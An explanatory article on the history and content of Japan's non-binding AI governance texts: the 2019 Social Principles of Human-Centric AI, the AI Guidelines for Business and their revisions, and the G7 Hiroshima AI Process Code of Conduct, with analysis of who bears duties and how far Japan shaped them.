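# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the AI Guidelines for Business

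## The 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are seven principles for a society that uses artificial intelligence. The Japanese government adopted them on 29 March 2019. They carry no penalties. Later Japanese AI policies build on them, including the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in 2024.

Guidance of this kind is soft law, which carries no legal penalty and relies on voluntary effort, reputation and contracts. Hard law means statutory duties that the state can enforce. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, describes the Japanese approach as promoting voluntary initiatives by businesses through non-binding guidelines, instead of binding rules that apply to every sector. Japan does have binding rules for individual sectors. For example, it changed its safety rules so that unmanned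 vehicles could use public roads in 2020.

The Cabinet Office, which draws up strategy for the whole government, published the Social Principles. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for industry, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) for telecommunications. According to Ichikawa, only these two ministries have any expertise in AI, and the Cabinet Office borrows most of its staff from them for short terms. The two ministries are also rivals. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a critical history, draws on interviews with three members of the government's expert committees, one of whom attributed MIC's odd phrase "AI network society" to a struggle among ministries over who would control AI, because networks were MIC's territory.

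The principles also presuppose Society 5.0, the government's vision of a human-centric society that joins digital and physical systems to achieve growth and solve social problems. It follows the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. In January 2016, three years before the principles, the Cabinet approved the plan that introduced the idea, with AI as one of its pillars.

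### From Takamatsu to the Cabinet Office

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) acted first. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu, where the MIC minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight tentative principles for AI research and development. The Japan Times (2016) reported that they included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. According to slides by Tsuchiya (2018), Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead international discussions with a view to guidelines in a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, and the other countries agreed. Their agreement covered only the discussions. The ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and a list of joint projects. MIC's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* lists the AI proposal separately,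 as "distributed material".

That October MIC convened an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which in July 2017 published draft research and development guidelines "for international discussions". The draft listed nine principles, up from eight: collaboration between systems, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Its introduction states that it is "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as a step toward regulation. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* reports one drafter's explanation of why the guidelines are so general. Computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, legal scholars replied that they must, and both could accept abstract soft-law wording.

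In 2018 the work moved up to the Cabinet Office, which set up a council chaired by Osamu Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo. Its vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led the AI task force of Keidanren, the main business federation. Eleven of the 25 members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, Maruyama (2023) ran a quantitative text analysis on the minutes of the council's eight meetings that year, tracing how the principles developed through the topics raised at each one. The analysis can show what the members discussed and when, but not whose views prevailed, because the 2018 minutes stop before the public consultation and the council settled several of the most contested points after that.

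The consultation ran from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and received 115 comments, 92 of them from ten organisations. Officials listed their replies in a table, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019). The council reviewed the resulting edits at its last session, on 28 February. The minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), show that the council overruled the officials several times.

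The software industry group BSA got some of the changes it wanted. It asked for a statement that not all AI raises the risks of using personal data, and the final text includes one. It also objected that a clause under which people must be able to obtain an appropriate explanation of an AI system's use was too prescriptive, and proposed an assessment of what level of explanation would be appropriate instead. The council added that explanations depend on the use as well as the situation, which Fujitsu had also urged, but it kept the "must" in the Japanese original, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019). The official English translation uses "should", which is closer to what BSA wanted.

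BSA also wanted the government to publish its non-confidential data in machine-readable form. Officials had added this to the draft, but Kitano observed that their wording covered all government data without limit and that the council could not commit to it. The final text has no such clause.

### What the document contains

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has three layers. The top layer, called the basic philosophy, consists of three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too much or letting others use it to control their behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social disparities as well as the environment and climate change.

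The middle layer is the "AI-Ready Society", a society that has made the changes it needs to get the most out of AI. The council lists five areas of change: human potential, social systems, industrial structures, innovation systems and governance. For example, citizens should know that bias in data can come from statistics, from social conditions or from malice. Companies should plan their business on the assumption that they will use AI, and all information should exist in a form that AI can analyse. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* objects that this makes society adapt to the technology, when it should be the other way round. The criticism fits the name and much of the detail, though the council begins the same chapter by insisting that humans must decide what they are using AI for.

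The seven principles form the third layer. The council addressed them to society at large, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", and the duties within each principle fall on different people.

| Principle | What the council asks for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | No infringement of fundamental rights; safeguards against over-dependence and manipulation; systems that everyone can use | Everyone involved in developing, delivering and using AI |
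| Education and literacy | An accurate understanding of AI among decision-makers; basic AI, mathematics and data science for all ages; some ethics and social science for developers | Policy makers, managers, developers and users; schools, with help from companies and citizens |
| Privacy protection | Protection in proportion to the sensitivity of the data; accurate data; a real say for individuals over their own data | Everyone who handles personal data, including the government |
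| Security | Research on risks, risk management and cybersecurity; no reliance on one or a few AI systems | "Society" |
| Fair competition | No unfair data collection, unfair competition or infringement of sovereignty by whoever dominates AI resources | Dominant countries and companies, by implication |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination; explanations that fit the use; opportunities for open dialogue | Nobody by name |
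| Innovation | Collaboration across borders and sectors; shared data and computing; methods for testing AI; deregulation | Universities, research institutes and companies; the government for deregulation |

The principles rarely say what a particular actor must do. The council did not specify who has to provide explanations, the duty that matters most to someone whom an AI system has turned down. Deregulation is one of the few exceptions: the government "must proceed with regulatory reforms" to remove obstacles to AI. The scope is also very wide. The council declined to define AI and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general", even though the bankers' association, Fujitsu and others had complained in the consultation that this was too vague.

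In two short paragraphs, the council wrote that developers and operators should "establish and comply with" their own principles for developing and using AI, in line with the three values and the seven social principles. The section sets no minimum content or deadline and names no one to check the result. The council reasoned that many countries, organisations and companies were still discussing such principles, so it was better to reach an international consensus quickly and share it in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", almost the same words Takaichi used in 2016. The newspaper Nikkei, which had seen a draft, reported that companies would be responsible for explaining AI decisions and that the rules would serve as a basis for legislation, according to a summary by Science & Technology Office Tokyo, *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*. The adopted text commits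 the government only to reflecting the principles in its policies. The OECD's policy database still lists them as active and non-binding in a December 2025 entry, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025).

The principles leave out some difficult subjects. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* cites a council member as saying that the council debated a principle against military AI, in line with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war, but dropped it to keep international agreement possible. A footnote in the Japanese original, omitted from the English version, lists five concerns that the European Commission's experts had raised without reaching agreement, including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens without consent and lethal autonomous weapons. According to the footnote, Japan should consider these concerns in future as necessary.

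### How far "human-centric" goes

Council member Haruo Takeda of Hitachi objected to the term "human-centric". He told a UNESCO forum in Morocco that putting humans at the centre had badly harmed the environment around them, and suggested "human-oriented" instead. The more practical difficulty is determining what the term rules out.

Suppose a lender's software uses personal data to predict which applicants will default. It predicts better than the loan officers, who have stopped questioning it. Under the Social Principles, the lender clearly may not infringe applicants' fundamental rights or discriminate against them without justification. Applicants should also learn that AI is in use, how the lender obtains and uses the data, and what it has done to make sure the results are appropriate.

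The text is much less strict about the officers' dependence on the software. The council called it "desirable" to have mechanisms, such as literacy education, that keep people from becoming over-dependent. It also wrote that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI, but a lender could argue that it did so when it chose to rely on the software. An applicant gets no right to have a human reconsider the case. If the refusal was a mistake, those who developed, supplied and used the system share the responsibility "depending on the nature of the problem", but the council did not specify the proportions.

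The council considered going further with a clause on human intervention, but dropped it. JEITA, the electronics industry association, had suggested in the consultation that humans should be able to step in to restrain excessive automation. Officials drafted a clause on designing systems so that a person can intervene and judge, and one of them pointed out that the EU's draft guidelines had something similar, such as a stop button. Kitano objected that a human who intervenes in a highly accurate system may make its results worse. Koichi Hori, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, cited research on aircraft collision avoidance in which AI usually beats people. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN said Europeans still thought of AI as a tool under full human control, while he thought the Japanese idea was closer to working together with AI. He mentioned Article 22 of the EU's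 data protection regulation, which he described as a right not to go along with the results of automated profiling. The representative of the Japan Medical Association sided with them, and Kitano concluded that requiring human intervention where quality was assured could mean accepting avoidable deaths. At the same session, the council also cut a proposal to teach people how to avoid trusting automated decisions too much, reasoning that lessons about the limits of AI already covered it.

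Kitano's argument works well for collision avoidance, where everybody agrees on what a good outcome is and a slow human response can kill people. It is much weaker for lending. An applicant who doesn't believe a person would predict defaults better may still want one to look at the case, perhaps because the data are wrong or because something has changed that the software can't detect. The argument also depends on somebody having assured the system's quality. The council called for methods of confirming quality and reliability, but did not say who should apply them or how accurate a system must be.

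### The OECD and G20 principles

Two non-binding sets of international AI principles followed within three months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted its principles in May 2019. The G20, chaired by Japan, adopted its own in June, modelled on the OECD's.

The OECD text has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five recommendations to governments follow, on research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. Most of this overlaps with the Japanese document. Fair competition, though, has no principle of its own at the OECD. (Cabinet Office officials had found neither competition nor innovation in the EU's draft, and thought Japan could promote both as original contributions.)

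The two documents differ more in who has to act. The OECD addresses its five principles to "AI actors", who develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and keeps its advice to governments separate. Japan's council wrote its seven principles mainly for the state and society, and left developers to write their own. The OECD text is also firmer on the lender's case, calling for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", where appropriate to the context, and for enough information to let people harmed by an AI system challenge the outcome.

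Japan helped to start the process. Two weeks before the Takamatsu meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi would call for discussions involving the OECD, and the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* (2022) traces the later G7 and OECD talks to it. Ichikawa also dates Japan's active role in the OECD principles from 2016. Sudo and another council member, Susumu Hirano, sat on the OECD's expert group and presented Japan's principles there while the council was still drafting them.

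Japanese influence on the OECD's wording is harder to establish. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* quotes three committee members, all of whom believed that the Japanese documents had shaped the OECD's, but all three had helped to write the Japanese documents. Two of them also said that drafting largely meant comparing and combining principles that already existed abroad, from bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE. Because the Japanese and OECD drafters borrowed from the same sources, similarities between their documents are weak evidence of influence, and neither the interviews nor the February minutes identify an OECD clause that began as a Japanese one.

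Nikkei had reported that Japan would ask G20 members to adopt its seven principles at the Osaka summit in June 2019. The G20 instead endorsed the OECD's five principles, which include the phrase "capacity for human determination". Japan therefore endorsed that phrase about three months after its own council had removed a clause on human intervention.

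## The AI Guidelines for Business

In 2019 the Cabinet Office's council told companies to write their own AI principles, without saying what those had to contain. The AI Guidelines for Business provide much of that content. MIC and METI first issued them on 19 April 2024 and have revised them about once a year since. They are soft law, and they apply to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI in its work, including public bodies.

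### Three guidelines become one

By 2022, Japanese companies had three sets of government AI guidelines to consult. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) lists them as MIC's AI R&D Guidelines (2017), MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines (2019) and METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, version 1.1 (2022). The first contained the nine principles for building AI systems, and the second principles for using them. The third set goals for a company's internal AI governance and gave hypothetical examples of how to reach them.

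The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (MIC and METI, 2026) shows which earlier documents the Guidelines draw on. The opening values and general principles come from the Social Principles, rearranged to fit foreign texts such as the OECD's. The detailed principles for companies incorporate MIC's two documents, and the governance chapter follows METI's.

Generative AI prompted the merger. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of government advisers led by the engineering professor Yutaka Matsuo, said the government needed to consider revising the existing guidelines. The two ministries then worked on a single text but used separate expert bodies. METI set up a new group, while MIC used its Conference toward AI Network Society, by then chaired by Osamu Sudo, who had also chaired the 2019 council.

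In November 2023 The Japan Times reported that officials were not considering penalties but were considering a certification system for the protection of personal information and transparency by AI developers, as well as regulations in eight industries, including finance, medical care and broadcasting. The current Guidelines contain neither the certification system nor the industry regulations. ASPIC, a trade association for cloud companies, has since started a narrower certification scheme, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It certifies services that disclose such things as which AI model they run and whether they use customers' data for training.

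The public consultation on the draft ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024. It drew 3,947 comments, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024), compared with 115 for the Social Principles. The ministries' published reply attributes 3,506 of them to individuals and 441 to 47 organisations. Commenters included Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, Keidanren, publishers, the record industry and an association for anime and film culture.

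### Roles, principles and the governance cycle

The current text is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, dated 31 March 2026. The ministries divide the material into why, what and how, and the main text covers the first two. The "why" is the kind of society they want, described using the three values of the Social Principles. The "what" is a list of principles and tasks for companies. The "how" is in a longer appendix, with examples, a checklist, a worksheet and notes on contracts.

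Companies have different tasks depending on their role. An AI developer builds AI systems, which includes collecting data and training models. An AI provider puts a system into a product or service and supplies it to others. An AI business user uses that product or service in its business. One company can have several roles at once.

The ministries leave out two groups. They give no tasks to data providers, who supply the data that AI learns from, because they hold the companies that develop, provide or use AI responsible for that data. The other group is non-business users, people who do not use AI in a business but use it privately or are helped or harmed by it, such as patients or job applicants. Companies have tasks that concern non-business users, but these users are not among the intended readers.

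The ministries expanded the seven principles of 2019 into ten common guiding principles by splitting the combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three and adding safety. Each company should carry out the first seven itself: a human-centric approach, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Companies are expected to pursue the other three together with society: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The bigger change is that the guidelines call on companies to act, whereas the 2019 council wrote mainly for the state. Under accountability, for example, each company should now appoint a responsible person and settle by contract or public commitment who is responsible for what.

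The guidelines also bring back human intervention, which the 2019 council had dropped. Under fairness, the ministries ask companies to "consider implementing timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone", which still leaves the choice to the company. They also want companies to protect the people who intervene from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. They suggest training, and having reviewers work out their own reasons before they approve an AI's judgment.

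A table then adds coded items for each role. In "D-3) i.", D stands for developer, 3 for the third principle (fairness) and i for the first item, which concerns bias in data. P and U stand for provider and business user. The table has 13 entries for developers (one of them a repeat), 11 for providers and seven for business users. A cell with only a dash means that the common principle applies without additions, as it does for all three roles under the human-centric, education and fair competition principles.

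To put all this into practice, the ministries recommend agile governance, a repeated cycle in place of fixed rules, on the grounds that technology and society change too quickly for rules to keep up. It has five steps:

1. The company analyses the system's benefits and risks, public acceptance and other outside conditions.
2. It decides whether to develop, provide or use the system at all. If so, it sets goals for governing it.
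3. It designs and runs a management system to reach those goals, and tells outsiders about the goals and how they are going.
4. It monitors whether the management system works, and improves it.
5. It repeats the analysis as conditions change, for example when a new law arrives, and revises the goals if necessary.

The effort should be proportionate to the risk, meaning how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. This makes sense for a text that covers both spam filters and self-driving cars. The weakness is that the company sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. The appendix encourages it to consider outside stakeholders' opinions, which is a much weaker check than an independent audit.

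### One hiring tool, three companies

The ministries list an AI recruitment assistant for interviews and evaluations among the benefits of newer AI in their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026). Suppose that a software lab builds a model that scores recorded job interviews. A vendor turns it into a recruitment product, and a retailer uses that product to choose who gets to the next round. In the first year the tool passes 60 of every 100 applicants under 40, but only 36 of every 100 who are older. (These figures are invented.) Age is one of the grounds of discrimination that the ministries name. The items that bear most directly on the problem are these:

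| Company | Item | What the ministries ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lab (AI developer) | D-3) i. | Control data quality, train on representative data and check for unfair bias |
| | D-3) ii. | Consider bias from other technical elements, such as prompts and connected services |
| | D-7) i. | Tell the vendor about measures against bias, and that performance may change in use |
| Vendor (AI provider) | P-3) i. | Regularly evaluate inputs, outputs and reasons for decisions; ask the lab to re-evaluate if necessary |
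| | P-7) i. | Tell the retailer how to use the tool properly |
| Retailer (AI business user) | U-3) i. | Enter fair data, watch for bias in prompts and take responsibility for whether to use the results |
| | U-7) i. | Tell applicants about the AI, have people make a reasonable judgment and explain it on request |

Any of the three could have caused the gap. The lab may have had few older people in its training data, the vendor may have connected a biased source of information, or the retailer may have told the tool to look for "youthful energy". The vendor is the most clearly responsible for finding out, because it is expected to monitor the tool after the sale under P-3) i. If the vendor also fine-tunes the lab's model (trains it further on its own data), it counts as a developer too, and the D items also apply to it.

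The information about bias may not reach the retailer. D-7) i. covers what the lab tells the vendor about bias, but the corresponding list in P-7) i. covers accurate data, personal data and how the model learns from prompts. For warnings about bias, the retailer must rely on the general accountability principle, under which companies should explain to stakeholders how bias might enter a system.

The main text has no rule on when to withdraw a tool and sets no pass-rate threshold, for hiring or anything else. A rule could, for example, require withdrawal whenever one group's pass rate falls below 80% of the other's. This tool would fail, because the older applicants' rate is 36/60, or 60%, of the younger group's. The main text defines unfair bias as a disadvantage that "cannot be rationally explained". The ministries also accept that some bias is unavoidable, and ask each company to determine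 whether it is allowable in view of human rights and diverse cultures. The lab could retrain the model and the retailer could have staff reassess every rejected applicant, or they could decide that the gap has a rational explanation and keep using the tool.

Companies have run into this problem. In MIC's 2024 survey and interviews, one company said it had made a risk assessment sheet but found it hard to set an objective standard for when to approve a use of AI. Others said they couldn't tell whether a specific case complied.

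On paper, a rejected applicant is still better off under the Guidelines than the borrower rejected by a lender's software was under the Social Principles. U-7) i. clearly sets out the retailer's tasks, which are to provide notice, human judgment and an explanation. But if the retailer ignores them, the applicant can't enforce the Guidelines and would have to find a claim under an existing law.

### Revisions and the treatment of AI agents

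Version 1.01 (November 2024) was a light update. MIC's *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024) describes it as bringing the text up to date, and schedules substantive revisions for the end of the financial year.

Those became version 1.1, dated 28 March 2025. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, the ministries defined unfair bias, added the advice on protecting human judgment from bias, and asked companies to respond appropriately to people disadvantaged by an AI evaluation. All three changes matter in the hiring case. The ministries also told companies to keep illegal copies out of training data, and divided the risks of AI into technical risks, which come from AI systems, and societal risks, which already existed and may be amplified by AI.

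Version 1.2 moved discriminatory outputs from the technical to the societal risks. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) explains that this was because identifying a risk of this kind takes legal and ethical evaluation as well as an assessment of technical characteristics. The ministries also clarified the roles. In MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), the developer's role ended with building and training the system, but in Version 1.2 it includes later adjustments to the model.

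The most important additions concern AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. Physical AI, such as a self-driving vehicle, uses sensors, works out how to achieve an objective humans have set, and acts without human intervention. In the appendix, the ministries warn that such systems may do things nobody intended, give attackers more targets and be harder to control.

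Version 1.2 does not require a human to confirm what an agent does, although some commentators have read it that way. The main text mentions agents only in definitions and background, and no coded item is specifically about them. The relevant advice is in the appendix and, like everything else in the Guidelines, is voluntary. According to Oh-Ebashi, it covers mechanisms that incorporate human judgment, and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs. 日本時事新聞 describes these as points to bear in mind, and notes that it was hard to tell which of the three roles should act on them.

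The experts had disagreed about how much the Guidelines should say about agents. In February 2026, one comment in METI's expert group suggested adding isolated environments and minimal permissions for agents, but questioned whether general security advice belonged in the Guidelines. Another favoured mentioning agents but leaving definitions and specific risks for a later year. In March, the group heard that the security principle called only for reasonable measures given the technology of the time, and that it should mention concrete ones such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. The main text, published 26 days later, kept the "reasonable measures" wording and did not mention sandboxing.

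On 30 October 2026 MIC opened the next review, and officials conceded that the advice on agents was basic and poorly organised. 日本時事新聞 reports that they proposed separate measures for each role. To limit an agent's permissions, the developer would restrict the data the model consults, the provider would restrict its access to tools, and the business user would regularly check that it was staying within those limits. For human approval, the developer would design the model with approval in mind, the provider would add a way to request it, and the business user would set the procedure. For robots, the proposals include emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software. The officials have not settled the wording, and asked the experts whether any of the measures would be too difficult for companies.

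A separate working group is revising the list of risks. Its chair is Hiroshi Nakagawa, who took part in the 2019 debate on human intervention. The group's rules make openness the default, but officials withheld their papers for all three meetings between August and October, and the minutes don't record what members said, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The ministries plan to publish the updated Guidelines in late March 2027.

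### Why companies comply, and how many do

The ministries warn that a company may lose business if society considers its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. This reputational pressure works only if outsiders learn that the company's efforts fall short, which is unlikely with a hiring tool whose pass rates nobody outside the three companies has seen.

A supplier that promises in a contract to follow the Guidelines has a legal obligation to that customer. In 2024, some suppliers told MIC they were worried because customers were asking them to comply and treating the voluntary text as something to follow to the letter. In a draft handbook of March 2026, the ministries list contract work among the uses of the Guidelines that companies have reported.

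Public procurement adds some pressure. The government took the Guidelines into account in its May 2025 rules on buying and using generative AI. It is now considering expanding those rules to cover agents, with a proposal that staff confirm irreversible operations, such as money transfers. Government suppliers could therefore face requirements for human confirmation that are not in the Guidelines. It is unknown how many contracts have depended on the Guidelines or the procurement rules.

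The Guidelines give METI and MIC no power to punish anyone, so regulators can act only under other laws. The ministries remind companies to obey existing laws, such as the law on personal information. Another guideline, issued in December 2025 under the AI Promotion Act, also relies on voluntary efforts.

MIC has run two surveys on the use of the Guidelines. In one, in October 2024, it collected 80 responses from members of three industry associations. Of the respondents, 79% knew of the Guidelines and 40% had used them, but only 9% had used the checklist or worksheet, which are meant to turn the principles into practice. Companies complained that the text was abstract, that the roles were confusing and that it offered little to small firms. One respondent had given up trying to read it. Version 1.2 addresses some of these complaints by making the roles clearer, as do the draft handbook and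 a new chatbot that answers questions about the Guidelines.

MIC's second survey, in October and November 2025, drew 120 responses from 112 companies in five associations. Awareness was 81% and use was 46%. The six-point increase in use is weak evidence that use actually grew. Chance alone could easily produce it in samples of this size, and one of the added associations was the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably care about the subject more than most. For the same reason, both surveys probably overstate use among Japanese companies in general.

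The most common uses were writing or updating internal rules, sharing the Guidelines within the organisation and prioritising risks. When MIC asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of governance they stressed most, 67 chose security measures. Only 18 chose human judgment and 11 chose bias in AI models, the two aspects that matter most to the rejected applicant.

There is no good evidence on whether the Guidelines have made AI systems safer or fairer. Both surveys relied on companies' own accounts, and neither measured whether a company had changed or withdrawn a system because of the Guidelines. A third survey, which began on 7 October 2026, is much broader and covers 32 associations as well as local governments.

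## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The AI Guidelines for Business also contain principles that Japan negotiated in the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023 to develop rules for advanced AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Its members agreed on three voluntary documents: a set of principles, a Code of Conduct for developers and a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the Code.

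The G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to study international rules for generative AI. The Guidelines list the later steps. Ministers met in September, and a wider meeting followed at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October. On 30 October the leaders endorsed the Code of Conduct and the principles for developers. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers adopted the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combined these with an OECD report on generative AI, plans for joint projects, and principles for everyone else who deals with AI.

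At that point the G7 had no way to tell whether anyone was following the Code. Italy made monitoring a priority of its 2024 presidency. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the Code, in line with a declaration ministers made in Trento that March. In December 2024 the G7 agreed on a reporting framework, which opened on 7 February 2025.

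### Twelve principles and a Code of Conduct

The process focuses on advanced AI systems, the G7's term for the most capable foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The G7 set no size or capability threshold for which systems count.

Each of the 11 principles for developers is a goal of a sentence or so. The Code of Conduct repeats them as 11 actions and adds detail:

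| | Action for developers | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Internal and independent external testing at several stages, especially before release |
| 2 | Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Monitoring; prizes for outsiders who find problems |
| 3 | Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | A report on every significant new release, with details of safety evaluations |
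| 4 | Share information and report incidents | Exchanges with other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | Regular updates; staff training |
| 6 | Invest in security | Protection of model weights; detection of insider threats |
| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content | Watermarks, where technically feasible |
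| 8 | Prioritise research on reducing risks | Work on bias, disinformation and the protection of children |
| 9 | Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges | Climate, health and education |
| 10 | Develop and adopt international technical standards | Standards for watermarking, testing and cybersecurity |
| 11 | Protect personal data and intellectual property | Checks on training data; safeguards for copyrighted content |

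A separate text for "all AI actors" extends the 11 principles, "when and as relevant and appropriate", to those who provide or use advanced AI systems. It adds a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. Under this principle, people should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, and should share information about new risks.

The most specific part of the Code is the list of risks under action 1. Developers should test whether a system makes it easier to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state groups. They should also test for offensive cyber capabilities, such as discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and check whether a model can copy itself or train other models. The list also includes interference with critical infrastructure, discrimination, threats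 to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

Developers commit only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The G7 wanted testing and safeguards to keep systems from posing "unreasonable risks", but it did not define that term or say which test results should stop a release. A developer whose model proved useful for making a biological weapon would have to judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

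The provisions on incidents are similarly loose. Under action 2, developers should keep records of reported incidents and work with others to fix the problems. Under action 4, they should share information, including with public authorities "as appropriate", about safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Code does not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or name an authority to receive reports.

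Under Action 6, developers should keep the weights of advanced systems in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. These measures are meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", so developers can presumably still choose to publish their weights.

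The Code would do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. It lists harmful bias among the risks to test for, but none of its 11 actions gives people human review or an explanation of an AI's decision.

### How much came from Japan

Japan chaired the talks and has promoted the results ever since. It is much less clear that Japanese policy shaped what the G7 agreed.

The Guidelines cannot have been the source of the Hiroshima principles and Code, because they appeared in April 2024. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) includes a timeline that places the Guidelines after the G7 ministers' statement, and a chart that lists the Hiroshima principles and Code among the foreign texts that informed them. Officials were drafting the Guidelines during the G7 talks, so they could have carried ideas from one to the other. Any influence from texts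 Japan had already published must have come through the Social Principles, the older ministry guidelines or the OECD principles.

The closest model for the Code is a set of eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the White House announced in July 2023. All eight have a counterpart in the Code, in actions 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, often in nearly the same words. Both texts mention self-replication, insider threats to unreleased model weights, and "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for finding flaws. Both add that cyber capabilities may have useful defensive applications. The Code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", which is the language of a pledge. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the White House had said that it wanted the commitments to support and complement Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima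 AI Process.

A Japanese contribution is most plausible in the remaining actions and the twelfth principle. Action 5, on governance policies, resembles METI's 2022 governance guidelines. Action 10, on standards, partly resembles the principle of collaboration between systems in MIC's 2017 draft, and action 11 partly resembles the privacy principles in several Japanese texts. The twelfth principle resembles the 2019 principle of education and literacy. But the OECD principles and the advice to governments published with them also cover risk management, standards, privacy and skills. According to MIC and METI, the G7 based the Code on the OECD principles. How much Japan had shaped those principles is uncertain. The article *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the Code as building on existing policies across the G7's members.

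Two things suggest that Japan did not have a large influence on the content. The 12 principles omit fair competition, which Cabinet Office officials saw in 2019 as an original idea that Japan could promote. The list of extreme risks is also unlike earlier Japanese policy. Ichikawa argues that Japan does not share Western anxiety about future AI systems that might threaten humanity. By Ichikawa's count, 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy concerned governance, compared with 24% in the United Kingdom's strategy, 26% in the United States' and 65% in the EU's.

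The Code's voluntary form fits what Japan had wanted since the Takamatsu meeting of 2016, but this is also weak evidence of Japanese influence, since the American commitments and the OECD principles were voluntary too. Ichikawa's account of Japanese strategy explains the pattern better. Japan recognises that it can neither set standards through market power, as the United States can, nor lead global standardisation, as the EU can. It has therefore concentrated on getting others to agree on core principles, so that different national systems can work together. That aim gave Japan, as chair, good reason to use wording that the Americans and Europeans already accepted. Japan probably had much more influence on whether there was an agreement than on its wording, though only the negotiating drafts could show who proposed what.

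### How the Guidelines took in the Hiroshima texts

The Hiroshima Process clearly influenced the Guidelines, whose first version had a section on advanced AI systems based on the Hiroshima principles. The ministries have since changed whom that section addresses and how firmly it does so.

In Version 1.1, MIC and METI wrote that businesses involved in advanced AI systems "should comply with" the 12 principles in addition to the ten common guiding principles. AI providers and AI business users were to follow the first 11 only within an appropriate scope. The ministries wrote that developers of advanced systems should also comply with the Code of Conduct, which they summarised in the main text and included in full in the appendix.

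In Version 1.2, MIC and METI say that businesses involved in "all AI systems" should follow the G7's principles for all AI actors. The main text now includes the complete Code, with its list of extreme risks. However, developers of advanced systems are now only "encouraged to refer to" the Code, whereas the earlier version said they should comply with it. In both versions, developers of advanced systems who follow the Code are expected to take part in the reporting framework.

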